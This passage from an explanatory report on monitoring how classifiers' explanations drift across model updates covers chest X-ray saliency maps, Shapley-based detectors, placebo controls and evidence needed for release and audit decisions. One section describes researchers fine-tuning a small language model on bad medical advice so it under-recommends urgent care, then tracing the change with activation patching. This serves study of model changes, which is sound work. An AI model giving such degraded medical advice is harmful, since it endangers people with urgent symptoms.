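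The maps also did not identify mistakes reliably. DenseNet-121's maps separated correct findings from false alarms no better than guessing at the training hospital, with an AUC of 0.48, and did better in Hanoi, at 0.62. The classifier's own confidence was a better guide at both sites, with AUCs of 0.65 at the training hospital and 0.69 in Hanoi. After adjusting for confidence, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. Adding the maps to an error detector fitted at the training hospital therefore made the detector worse in Hanoi. Keeping the half of the Hanoi findings with the highest confidence reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%.

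Chapagai and colleagues think that the maps fail because a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence in the chest, so its map looks as sensible as any other. They looked only at where the maps were concentrated, and comparing written reasons might work better. Their result conflicts with the graph study less than it seems to, because Szandala and Raczkowski monitored batches of 64 graphs for a shared change, which is much easier than deciding whether one particular label is wrong.

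### Explaining the change itself

Even when a comparison reveals a real change in the classifier, it does not identify the cause. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that an explanation should address the shift in behaviour between two versions together with the update that produced it. Several of their ten requirements resemble precautions that a careful drift check already takes, such as measuring both versions on the same inputs, testing whether the result survives paraphrasing and retraining, and keeping records. Others go further, requiring the explanation to locate the change inside the model where possible, show that it causes the new behaviour, distinguish the effects of this particular update from those any update would have, and suggest a way to reverse the shift.

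In the main experiment, researchers trained a small language model on bad medical advice. The share of urgent cases in which it recommended immediate help fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. In one example, importance scores for the new version alone pointed to the word "headache", but a comparison with the old version showed that "mild" had gained the most importance. To test for a cause, the researchers copied the old version's internal activity into one late layer of the new version. This raised the new version's rate to 22.6%, and copying in the opposite direction lowered the old version's rate by 18.3 points. Doing the same in an early layer had no significant effect. Comparing explanations could not have provided this evidence about how the behaviour changed.

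They also trained a "placebo" version in the same way on good medical advice, and its rate did not change significantly. Another of their experiments shows why such a control matters. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to descriptions of urgent symptoms made the original Llama-3.1-8B recommend immediate help more often, but had almost no effect after the model was trained on bad medical advice. The phrase also had no significant effect on a placebo version trained on creative writing, so the data do not justify attributing the change to the medical advice. The margins of error are wide, however, and the two kinds of training may still differ in their effect.

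A moderation team could give its old classifier the same amount of extra training on ordinary comments and compare that version with the real update. The retrained copies used to measure the noise floor can't replace this control because they aren't trained on new material.

Comparing explanations can still be a useful first step, despite these limits. Ciaperoni and colleagues describe differences in importance scores as informative, though they stress that the evidence is correlational. Hemmat and Fatemi argue for comparison as a check on every update that takes little computation. Their method ran on ordinary processors, though they did not test it on text.

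Mougan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to monitor explanations as well as inputs. An input that the classifier doesn't use has a Shapley value of zero, so a change in that input alone would set off a test of the inputs but not a test of the explanations. They also prove that two cases with different predictions must have different Shapley values, because the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. But cases with different Shapley values can have the same prediction, as their example with the swapped ranges showed, so they describe their detector as a source of hints for engineers and don't claim that it predicts a loss of accuracy.

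### What each decision needs

How much evidence a team needs depends on what it will do with the result.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Choosing cases for human review | The judge's verdicts, and a random sample of pairs it marked SAME |
| Blocking a release | Drift clearly above that of retrained copies, deletion tests on the changed cases, and errors on labelled comments that test the new reason |
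| Telling an auditor that the update changed the classifier's reasons | All of the above, a placebo update, and a record of methods, failed tests and open questions |

Even a mediocre judge can be useful for human review. In the example from earlier sections, it flags 36 of 450 pairs, which a person can read in a little over half an hour. But the hospital study suggests that the classifier's confidence is a better guide to wrong labels than its explanations are. A reviewer with time for 100 comments might read the 36 flagged pairs, the 40 comments whose probabilities are closest to the cut-off, and 24 chosen at random.

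A drift rate alone should not block a release, because the new reason may be better than the old one. Hostility towards outsiders is arguably a better reason to remove "Go back where you came from, idiots" than one rude word. The decision should depend on whether the new reason leads to mistakes, which the team can test directly. If the new version has begun to highlight "from", for example, the team can write 200 harmless comments that contain the word, such as "Greetings from Leeds", and run both versions on them. If the old version flags 4 and the new one flags 30, the team has grounds to block the release, even if the judge was wrong about many of the other pairs. If the new version flags only 5, the team has no reason to block it over that word. The team needs much less evidence to delay an update for a day to run this test than to reject the update.

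An auditor must be able to check the claim. Ciaperoni and colleagues propose a transition report that identifies both versions and the update, gives how much behaviour shifted, and records whether the evidence for each finding is correlational or causal. They add that such a report does not by itself establish legal compliance. The report should also name the faithfulness test and justify the choice, since a company could otherwise pick whichever test favoured its explanations. Shanklin and colleagues discuss this problem for US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision.

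The wording of each claim should match the tests behind it. A comparison and a validated judge are enough to say "The explanations differed in meaning for 8% of comments, compared with 4% to 7% after routine retraining." Saying "The new version relies more on mentions of people's origins" also requires deletion tests, and saying "The new training data caused this" requires a placebo update as well.
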